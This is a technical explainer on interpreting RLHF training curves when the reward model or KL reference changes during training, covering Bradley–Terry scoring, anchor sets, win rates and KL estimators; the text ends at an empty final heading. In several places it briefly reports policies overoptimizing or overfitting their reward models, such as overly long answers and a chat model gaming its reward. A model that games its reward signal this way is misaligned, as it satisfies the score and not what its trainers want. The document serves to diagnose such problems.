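# Reading training curves when the reward model is learned during training

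## How reward models are trained and updated during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. Some papers call the reward model a preference model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

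Engineers monitor a reinforcement learning run by plotting the average reward model score, the policy's distance from its starting point, and some losses. If the reward model stays fixed, a lasting rise in the score comes from the policy. Many teams, however, update or retrain the reward model while the policy is still learning. The average score can then rise because the policy writes responses that the old reward model would also have scored higher, because the new reward model gives higher scores to the same responses, or both. To interpret the curves, readers therefore first need to know which parts of the system change, and when.

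### The training loop

A run starts from the initial policy, a language model that has been pretrained and then given supervised fine-tuning on example responses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides each iteration into generation, assessment and training. During generation, the policy produces one or more responses to every prompt in a batch. During assessment, the reward model assigns one number to each prompt and response pair. During training, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates responses for the next batch.

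PPO needs two models besides the policy and the reward model. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the initial policy, provides the probabilities used to measure how far the policy has moved. The critic, or value model, predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds that prediction and less likely if it falls short. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. In the standard setup, as Besta and colleagues describe it, the policy and the critic learn while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen.

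Some runs don't use a learned reward model. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer or run the tests, so the scoring rule changes only if the program does. When the scorer is a trained network, updating it during the run can change the scale of the rewards.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is typically a copy of a fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

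P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. For a prompt x with chosen response c and rejected response d, the loss is

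loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

averaged over all pairs. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, which makes 0.69 the value to expect from a model that has learned nothing. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead, and where the order is wrong it grows almost in proportion to the gap. Its slope with respect to the score difference has size 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people actually made. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it, and confident mistakes change it most. Teams usually report accuracy alongside the loss: the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score.

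The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and two reward models that make the same predictions for every comparison can still have different average scores.

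### KL, proxy reward and gold reward

The usual measure of how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the policy and reference distributions are identical. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the KL of whole responses also adds up token by token and can be larger for longer responses.

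Many teams subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to hold the policy near its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and detailed account from the AI company Anthropic, used

total reward = r − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

with λ = 0.001. Their KL typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, enough to turn an even choice into a 52.5% one. They thought it might be unnecessary. With a larger λ the penalty can take a visible bite out of the total, and anyone looking at a curve labelled "reward" should find out whether it shows r or the total.

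*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which the optimal policy assigns each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). No one can compute this for a real language model, because the normalising constant sums over all possible responses, but it shows that the reward model, the reference policy π₀ and λ together determine the optimal policy. If the reward model changes partway through a run, training is then moving the policy towards a different optimum.

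The policy trains against a score called the proxy reward, so named because it stands in for what the trainers want. The gold reward is whatever a study treats as the truth: people's judgments, an answer key, a known reward function or a larger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and could then score every policy with both the proxy and gold rewards. Overoptimization is the stretch of a run in which further training still raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

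Length is the simplest example. If the longer answer in the comparison data is nearly always the better one, a reward model fitted to that data may reward length itself. The policy's answers then grow longer, at first with some gain in quality, but the score keeps rising even after the answers are longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but they also report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

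### Why teams update the reward model

In the simplest arrangement, the comparison data comes from the initial policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe: sample two responses per prompt from the supervised model, collect a preference, fit the reward model, then start reinforcement learning. The reward model is therefore trained on the kind of text the initial policy writes, but reinforcement learning is meant to change what the policy writes.

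The trained policy can move very far from the initial one. Using Bai and colleagues' curves, Dong and colleagues put the average probability ratio between the two above e²⁵, or roughly 70 billion. Few responses late in such a run resemble anything in the original comparisons, so their scores are extrapolations. Bai and colleagues also found their reward models less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. They wanted updates so that the models would "stay on-distribution as RLHF policies improve".

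More data from the initial policy would not fully fix this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that even with unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the responses. A score works like a chess rating, which summarises results against a particular pool of opponents. If human choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the pool would affect only the arbitrary constants. Real choices need not follow it, and then a new pool can also change the relative scores of two old responses. Munos and colleagues prefer a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly, which is much less sensitive to the source of the data. A reward model retrained on newer responses may therefore give older ones different relative scores than its predecessor did, even if both models were trained correctly.

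### Four update schedules

The schedules differ mainly in how often the scoring rule changes.

| Schedule | Reward model | Policy | Scoring rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | Frozen after initial training | Moves every step | Never |
| Iterated retraining | Frozen within a round, replaced between rounds | Moves every step; may restart each round | At the start of a round |
| Asynchronous updating | Moves as new labels arrive | Moves every step | At the pace of labelling |
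| Co-training | Moves every step or every few steps | Moves every step | Every step or every few steps |

A fixed reward model gives the policy what Besta and colleagues call a "stationary reward objective". All the drift described above goes uncorrected, but the same reward model produces every score in the log.

Iterated retraining corrects the drift in rounds. Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could and collected new comparisons of its responses from crowdworkers. They mixed these with the old comparisons, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. To keep the responses varied, they deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and from different rounds. They called the procedure "online" but noted that this usage was unconventional, since each round trained a new model instead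 of continuing to train the old one.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a larger reward model to simulate human choices. In one baseline, every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, the researchers reset both the reward model and the policy to their initial parameters and trained them again on all the data so far. Each reset breaks the training curves, because KL from the initial policy returns to zero and the rewards that follow come from a new reward model.

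Describing a run as "online RLHF" does not establish whether the reward model changed during training, because researchers use "online" in different ways. Dong and colleagues use "online iterative" to mean that the policy keeps producing new responses, all of which are labeled by a fixed preference model trained beforehand. Bai and colleagues mean that the reward model is replaced every week or so, and Asghari and colleagues mean that it is updated with every batch.

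Asynchronous updating is the oldest schedule in deep reinforcement learning for changing the reward model during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with three processes running at the same time. The first ran the agent and trained it on the current predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person for comparison. The third refitted the reward model to all comparisons so far and passed the new parameters to the first. The reward model therefore changed whenever new labels came in, not in fixed rounds. These changes came at an uneven rate because the team requested labels less often as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time training time doubled, and because the contractors worked unevenly. The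 team also chose reinforcement learning algorithms that were robust to a changing reward. When the team gathered all comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long volleys.

Co-training updates the reward model along with the policy at each step. In the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated human chooses between two of them per prompt. The reward model takes one update from those choices, and the policy is then updated using the new scores. The order of these updates affects the logged rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where the policy writes critiques and a second model scores them, also updates the scorer first, so that it has been trained on current output before it assigns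 rewards. Two neighbouring points on a reward curve therefore come from slightly different reward models.

People usually don't provide labels fast enough for updates this frequent, so the labels tend to come from other sources. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and the reward model is a discriminator trained jointly with the student, so the teacher's text takes the place of human choices. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the same idea at production scale. The model ranks its own responses on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and the team keeps updating this judge during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program can check. The report calls the judge a "critic", but unlike PPO's critic, it supplies the reward and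 so does the job of a reward model.

### The standard curves under a fixed reward model

The **reward** curve shows the average score of the current batch. If the reward model is fixed, a sustained rise means the policy now writes responses that the reward model rates higher. On the same prompts, a rise of one point predicts that people would prefer a new response to an old one roughly 73% of the time, as long as the reward model is still accurate for such responses. Some of the jitter comes from which prompts are in the batch, because the reward model may add a different arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt. Using a fixed set of evaluation prompts removes this source of jitter. The curve measures only proxy reward, so it cannot show overoptimization by itself.

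When KL is measured against the initial policy, only changes to the policy can move the curve. An increase is normal, and KL grew throughout training in the runs of Gao and colleagues. PPO software may also track a second KL, between the policy and a very recent version of itself. This indicates the size of the latest updates but gives little information about the total distance from the initial policy. The objective in *Kimi K2* likewise penalises distance from the previous policy, not the initial one. A KL value is therefore very hard to interpret unless its reference policy is named.

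When the reward model is fixed, its loss and accuracy describe training that ended before the policy started to learn, so both stay constant on a fixed validation set. They can still change if the team keeps collecting labels on new responses and tests the old reward model on them. A drop in accuracy then means that the pairs have become harder or less familiar. Bai and colleagues found that one reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 70% to 67% on test sets from successively better policies.

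**Value loss.** This is the critic's average squared error in predicting the return:

value loss = average over responses of Σₜ (V(x, y up to token t) − Gₜ)²

where V is the prediction and Gₜ the return computed from the observed rewards. It has no stationary target even in the simplest run. The critic predicts what the current policy will earn, and the policy keeps changing, so a jump in value loss under a fixed reward model can simply mean that the policy has improved faster than the critic could follow. The loss is also in squared reward units, and a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely makes the same relative error look four times as large. Runs with GRPO have no critic and no such curve.

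Response length is a token count that doesn't depend on a learned model, so it is the only curve here that keeps its meaning under all four schedules. Two common explanations for growth under a fixed reward model are that the policy is writing more reasoning that helps, and that it has learned that the reward model scores longer responses higher. *Kimi K2* notes that reinforcement learning often lengthens responses substantially, and that outside reasoning tasks the benefit often does not justify the extra tokens. The team set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it. Under a rule like that, a flat length curve may reflect the limit rather than how the reward model scores length.

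## Reading the reward curve when the reward model changes

Write S(π, r) for the average score that reward model r gives to responses from policy π, over a fixed set of prompts. The reward logged at step t is then

logged reward at step t = S(πₜ, rₜ)

The policy and the reward model both change during training, and each influences the other. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that in iterated retraining, the current policy generates the data used to train the next reward model, so a change in the policy also changes how outputs are scored.

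### Splitting a change in reward

Suppose a team trains a policy π₁ against r₁, replaces r₁ with r₂, and continues training until it has π₂. Adding and subtracting S(π₁, r₂) splits the change in logged reward:

S(π₂, r₂) − S(π₁, r₁) = [S(π₂, r₂) − S(π₁, r₂)] + [S(π₁, r₂) − S(π₁, r₁)]

The first bracket, the policy part, compares two policies under one reward model. The second, the reward-model part, compares two reward models on one policy's responses. An ordinary log does not include S(π₁, r₂), so the team has to compute it by running r₂ over saved responses from π₁.

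Take these averages as an example:

| | Scored by r₁ | Scored by r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from π₁ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Responses from π₂ | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The logged reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7, a change of −0.1. The policy change contributes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the reward-model change contributes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The logged curve goes down even though both reward models score π₂ above π₁.

Measuring the policy part with r₁ gives another answer, 1.4 − 0.8 = +0.6. The reward-model part, now measured on π₂'s responses, is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7, and the total is still −0.1. The two versions of the policy part differ by the interaction term:

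interaction = [S(π₂, r₂) − S(π₁, r₂)] − [S(π₂, r₁) − S(π₁, r₁)] = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

It is negative because switching to r₂ lowered π₂'s average by 0.7 points and π₁'s by only 0.5. π₂ may have learned a habit that r₁ overrated and r₂ does not, or r₂ may just use a more compressed scale. The rule r₂ = ⅔ · r₁ − 0.23 reproduces all four averages to within rounding, so we can't tell from these averages alone whether r₂ is a corrected reward model or a rescaled one.

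Neither split is more correct. With iterated retraining, measuring the policy part under r₂ has the advantage of following the order of events, since the team changed the reward model first and then trained the policy against it. With co-training, one can add up the policy parts from every step, but the sum can mislead. If a policy alternates between two styles while the reward model keeps changing to favour whichever style comes next, every step shows a gain even if the policy ends where it began. Judging progress over a long stretch requires scoring the policy at both ends with the same reward model.

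### Why raw scores from two reward models are not comparable

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, because r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the comparisons equally well for any function C of the prompt. Such an offset could account for the whole −0.5 in the example.

Such offsets cause problems when reward models are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to take the median or minimum score across several models, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in every training pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), whose reward model has several output heads and learns from new comparisons at every iteration, uses a similar centring term because the heads can otherwise drift arbitrarily in absolute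 value. Such a penalty sets the zero relative to the model's own training pairs. If the next round's pairs come from a better policy, the zero can move up with them, and an unchanged response then gets a lower score.

In principle the comparisons do determine the scale of the scores, because a one-point gap has to match a choice rate of about 73%. But if the labels contain no noise and the model already ranks every pair correctly, stretching all the scores always lowers the loss. How far they stretch then depends on the length of training, the regularisation and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had a version of this problem, because their simulated labeller always chose the response with the higher gold score, however small the gap. After the experiments they rescaled each proxy model's scores to fit a validation set of soft labels, which record a probability for each choice. *What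 Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise put its reward models on one scale before comparing how widely each one's scores varied across the initial policy's responses.

Adding an offset to the reward shifts the plotted curve without changing the optimal policy, while rescaling the reward can change both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy from preferences without a separate reward model, proves that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the formula from the previous section, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which normalising removes. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving λ.

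Retraining a reward model can also change the relative scores of old responses, and no offset or rescaling can describe that change. Retraining is meant to correct those relative scores, so a good method of comparison removes arbitrary differences in offset and scale and leaves the corrections visible.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a frozen collection of prompts and responses that every version of the reward model scores. Subtracting the average anchor score gives a curve with a common zero:

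anchored reward at step t = S(πₜ, rₜ) − average of rₜ over the anchor set

Suppose the anchor responses in the example average 0 under r₁ and −0.6 under r₂. The anchored curve then rises from 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 to 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3, even though the raw curve fell from 0.8 to 0.7.

| | r₁, anchored | r₂, anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from π₁ | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Responses from π₂ | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The rise of 0.5 is the sum of the policy part, which is still +0.4, and the reward-model part, which has changed from −0.5 to +0.1. The interaction is still −0.2, because subtracting a constant from each column does not change it.

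The anchors also help show whether r₂ is only a rescaled r₁, which the four averages left open. If it were, every gap would change by the same factor. Instead, π₁'s lead over the anchors grew from 0.8 to 0.9, while π₂'s lead over π₁ shrank from 0.6 to 0.4. The two reward models therefore differ by more than scale in how they score the responses, and someone should read π₂'s responses to find out why.

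Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this idea in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to language models. In their online runs, they trained a reward model before the first of two million episodes and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each retraining started from a random output layer, so the new version's zero and scale had no fixed relation to the previous version's. They therefore normalised every version to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting language model. A score of 1.5 from any version is thus 1.5 standard deviations above the starting model's average. Gao and colleagues also set the initial policy's average score to zero.

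The set of responses has to stay fixed, but the mean and standard deviation must be recomputed for each reward model. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, estimates them once and holds them fixed throughout policy training, which works because its reward model doesn't change. If the reward model does change, keeping these statistics fixed would mean subtracting the same mean before and after an update, so the jump would remain.

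The anchors should answer the same prompts as the responses on the curve, since C(x) can vary by prompt and cancels reliably only between responses to the same prompt. It also helps if the anchors differ clearly in quality. If they all come from a weak initial policy, they fix the zero but give little information about the scale among the much better responses that the policy writes later. With both weak and strong anchors, a team can check whether the gap between their scores has grown or shrunk.

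Where the scale matters, the simplest correction is to divide the scores by the standard deviation of the anchor scores. If the budget allows, a more informative correction is to keep a fixed set of comparisons that several people have labelled, and multiply each reward model's scores by the factor that makes its predicted probabilities best fit those labels. A one-point gap then means roughly the same thing under every version, at least for responses like those in the set.

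### Standardised scores and win rates

Anchored scores are not the only option, and many logs already use another unit, sometimes without a label.

| Unit | What it removes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus anchor average | Average offset on the anchor prompts | Nothing else; differences of scale remain |
| Score standardised on anchors | Offset and overall scale | The original probability units |
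| Score standardised on the current batch | Offset and overall scale | The policy's level, and so its progress |
| Win rate against frozen responses | Offset for each prompt, and scale | The size of each win |
| Win rate against the previous version | Offset for each prompt, and scale | A common baseline over time |

The reward curve is easiest to misread when rewards are standardised on the current batch. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the usual formula, which subtracts the batch mean from every reward and divides by the batch standard deviation to keep the gradients stable. The average standardised reward is zero in every batch, however good or bad the policy has become, so its plot is a flat line. Christiano and colleagues also normalised their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, because the comparisons do not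 determine the rewards' absolute level.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, standardise for a different purpose. When they compare each proxy reward model with a gold reward model, they want two models that differ only by an offset and a positive factor to count as identical. They then measure the distance between the two standardised score distributions, because comparing averages can miss differences among the highest scores, which affect policy training most. This distance depends only on the shapes of the distributions, so two models could come out as close even if they give high scores to different responses.

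A win rate avoids the problem of units because it depends only on which response scores higher. It is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the policy's response above a stored baseline response. Adding C(x) changes both scores equally, and multiplying by a positive number preserves their order. Eisenstein and colleagues report win rates against the supervised model alongside average rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used human judgments instead of the reward model. Throughout the run, labellers picked the best of four responses, two from the current policy and two from the starting model, which showed how often the policy won.

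A win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. Once a policy beats the baseline on 95% of prompts, even large improvements barely raise the win rate, so the team needs a stronger baseline. The team should then score some checkpoints against both baselines so that the two curves overlap.

Comparing each version with the one before it avoids saturation but makes the baseline move. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chat model for social apps and reports pre-launch win rates against both a fixed opponent and the preceding version. When human raters compared the versions with GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Against the preceding version, the reward model gave win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%, while human raters gave 50.2% to 52.5%. If the Bradley–Terry formula held and each of the four steps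 from version 3 to version 7 had a win rate of just 53.6%, the low end of the reward model's range, version 7 would have beaten GPT-4o about 51.5% of the time. The human comparisons with GPT-4o therefore show a smaller gain than the reward model's step-by-step figures imply. Nie and colleagues also refreshed the prompts for the reward model's win rates from time to time, which makes those figures even harder to combine across versions.

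### When the curve moves and the policy update does not

An offset that shifts the whole reward curve can have no effect on the policy update. GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, their average is 0.8 and their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If a new reward model scores all three 0.6 lower, the rewards become −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The plotted average drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but the advantages stay the same. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that multiplying the rewards for a prompt by a positive number and adding a constant leaves all the advantages unchanged.

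In one method from the same paper, the average reward cannot change. Wang and colleagues use a reward model that compares two responses instead of scoring one. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and each response earns 0.1 for every other response it beats. Eight responses make 28 pairs and therefore 28 wins, so the average is 3.5 wins per response and the average reward is 0.35, however good the responses are. Training still raised the win rate of a policy that answered without written reasoning from 23.7% to 34.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with stored ones from GPT-4.

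Their other method counts wins against eight anchor responses from a fixed reference policy, so the average reward can rise as the policy improves. They warn against drawing the anchors from the current policy, because the anchors then get stronger during training and the same response can earn less reward later.

The invariance to scale no longer holds when the total reward has other terms. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, combines a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear length penalty. If a new reward model's scores spread twice as widely, the same length penalty has half its former relative weight. An offset for the prompt still cancels within the group, because it adds the same amount to every total. PPO has no such group, and after a drop of 0.6 its critic still predicts rewards at the old level. Until the critic adjusts, ordinary responses look worse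 than expected, which can change the policy update even though the offset doesn't change the optimal policy.

### Plotting the run

On a plot of raw reward, a vertical line should mark each replacement of the reward model, and the curve should break there. Connecting the last score from r₁ to the first score from r₂ would make the change of reward model look like a change in the policy. At the break, the team can score the same saved responses from π₁ with both reward models and plot both scores. In the example, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, and their difference is the reward-model part of the change.

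Re-scoring older checkpoints with r₂ then extends the new curve backwards. This only requires running r₂ on stored responses, with no further policy training. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a precedent in robotics, the PEBBLE algorithm, which relabels all of the agent's past experience each time it updates the reward model. PEBBLE does this to keep learning stable, since the stored experience would otherwise mix rewards from different models. A plot of raw scores across updates mixes them in the same way. Scoring every checkpoint with every reward model gives the full cross-evaluation matrix, which helps diagnose overoptimization.

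Co-training has no natural breaks, so the team can save both models at regular intervals, re-score the saved policies with a few of the saved reward models, and plot the average anchor score next to the reward. The anchor responses never change, so any change in their average score comes from the reward model. These checks work best on a fixed set of prompts, separate from the training batches. *Rufus-Air*, for instance, tracked reward on prompts from the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark during training.

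Anchoring makes scores comparable across reward models, but the scores can still be wrong. Even under a single reward model, the curve can be a poor guide to the result. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compared several ways of distributing reward across a response and found that clear differences between the reward curves did not necessarily lead to large differences in final preference scores. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But as reinforcement learning moved a summarisation policy away from its starting point, they agreed less and less about how to rank its responses. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which ignores offset and scale, so no anchor set could have removed the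 disagreement.

Win rates judged by the reward model have the same limit. For version 12 of Meta's chat model, that win rate jumped to 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions, but fell to 43.7% on internal prompts. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth, which the reward model was supposed to predict, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

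## Reading KL and loss curves when their reference points move

A KL value compares the current policy with a reference policy. If a team replaces the reference partway through a run, the KL curve can drop to zero even though the policy has not changed. Similarly, a reward model's loss can change when the team replaces the pairs of responses it has to rank, and the critic's loss can change when the team replaces the reward model that supplies the rewards.

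### Which policy the KL curve measures from

The reference in RLHF is often the initial policy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *FewStepRL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning diffusion models (generators that start from noise and remove it step by step), also keeps the initial policy as its reference for the whole run. KL from the initial policy measures how far the policy has moved since training began. But the "KL" penalty in *FewStepRL* is a mean squared difference between the outputs of the current and initial models, so its values are not in nats and can't be compared with a language model's KL values.

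Other teams measure KL from a recent policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a mathematics policy and its reward model together, and resets the reference to a copy of the current policy at the start of every iteration. The KL and its slope are both zero at that point, so the penalty has no effect on the first update and can only resist later updates in the same iteration. A curve of this KL shows how large the recent steps were.

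The third choice is a moving average of checkpoints. Nie and colleagues used one for Meta's chat models, averaging the initial and intermediate checkpoints. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give the usual rule for the average's parameters after each step:

θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and η is a number slightly below 1. If the policy moves at a constant speed, the average trails it by 1/(1 − η) steps' worth of movement, or 100 steps when η is 0.99. The KL then levels off while the policy keeps moving away from where it started, so a flat curve indicates steady speed and not a policy that has stopped. Zhang and Ba also show that too large a learning rate or penalty can make the gap between policy and average swing back and forth, so this KL can oscillate without any change in the reward model.

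Teams move the reference because a fixed one can hold training back. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term may dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates. The remedy was to occasionally replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reset the optimizer's state. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives a similar reason for periodically updating the reference during runs of thousands of steps.

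Each reset also changes any curve that includes the penalty. Suppose the penalty coefficient λ is 0.05 and the KL has reached 36 nats. The penalty is then 1.8 points. The reset removes it, so total reward jumps by 1.8 points although the responses and their reward model scores haven't changed. The loss that GRPO logs can drop for the same reason. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if every response has equal weight, the reward part of the loss is zero at the first update on a batch, leaving only the KL term.

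*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) points out that some recent recipes for tasks with rule-based rewards drop the KL penalty. A team can still log KL from the initial policy in such a run.

### How software computes the number

Two teams with the same reference can still plot different KL values, because one may sum the KL over all the tokens in a response while the other averages it per token. If responses grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens and the KL stays at 0.02 nats per token, the summed KL doubles from 10 to 20 nats while the average doesn't change.

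Exact KL requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token, so most software estimates it from the tokens that the policy actually produced. Let w be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. Zhang and Ba compare several estimators, including these:

| Estimate for one token | Average equals the true KL? | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| −log w | Yes | Yes |
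| (log w)² / 2 | Only approximately | No |
| −log w + w − 1 | Yes | No |

A KL curve can therefore dip slightly below zero with the first estimator, but a negative value from either of the other two suggests a bug. All of this assumes that the current policy generated the tokens. If an older version generated them, the plain average no longer estimates the current policy's KL.

A dashboard may also contain a KL that measures the effect of speeding up response generation, not training progress. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, recommends checking the KL to responses generated in the BF16 number format when outputs change after such a speed-up.

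### Why the square root of KL acts as a distance

KL is zero when two policies are identical and can never be negative, so identical policies sit at the bottom of a smooth valley, where the slope is zero. The first term that matters for a small change is therefore quadratic. If δ is the change in the parameters, then

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples the KL and doubles its square root.

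If the language model were a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and training shifted only its mean, a shift of distance d would give a KL of exactly d²/2 nats. A shift of about 4.24 would give 9 nats, and a shift twice as long would give 36.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues plotted reward model score against the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and the points fell close to a straight line for much of training. They explained that supervised training had not optimised the initial policy for the reward, so a small change in the policy should alter the reward in proportion. The KL grows with the square of the policy change, which makes the change in reward proportional to √KL. The lines for policies of different sizes were also roughly parallel when the same reward model scored them, and the team suggested that a run on a small model might help predict the result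 for a large one.

They took the straight line as a sign that most of training stays in the region of small changes. That inference is weaker than the observation. With the shifted normal distribution and a reward that rises linearly in one direction, the average reward is exactly linear in √KL however far the mean moves. The pattern also came from reward models that stayed fixed during policy training, with a fixed reference. If either one changes, the old line has no reason to continue. (Gao and colleagues used the same √KL axis for gold reward, with a different shape of curve.)

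### Four rounds of 9 nats

Suppose a team trains in four rounds and measures KL from the policy at the start of each round. The log shows KL rising from 0 to 9 nats in every round, but the final policy's distance from the initial policy depends on the directions in which the policy moved.

If all four rounds push the policy in the same direction, the distances add. Each round covers √9 = 3 units, so the total distance is 12 and the KL from the initial policy is 12² = 144 nats. If each round moves at right angles to all the earlier ones, the squared distances, which are the KLs, add instead, and the total is 4 × 9 = 36 nats.

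| After round | KL from the round's start | KL from initial policy, same direction | KL from initial policy, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | 144 | 36 |

Both totals can be checked with the shifted normal distribution, where KL is half the squared shift. A KL of 9 nats requires a shift of √18. Four such shifts in the same direction have a combined length of 4√18, which gives a KL of 144 nats. Four shifts at right angles to each other have a combined squared length of 4 × 18 = 72, which gives 36 nats. The total can also be smaller than 36 nats. If the second round reverses the first and the fourth reverses the third, the policy ends where it began, at 0 nats.

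For real policies, 144 is not a strict upper limit, because √KL behaves like a distance only when the changes are small. If a policy has two possible responses, and training raises the probability of the first from 0.1% to 10% in one round and from 10% to 90% in the next, the logged KLs are about 0.37 and 1.76 nats. Adding their square roots and squaring the sum gives an upper limit of 3.7 nats, but the true KL from the initial policy is 5.9.

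The team can reliably measure the current policy's KL from the initial policy by keeping a copy of the initial policy. The current policy responds to a fixed set of prompts, and the team compares the log-probability of each response under the two policies. This needs no extra training, and it works however often the training reference has moved.

### What the optimal policy accumulates

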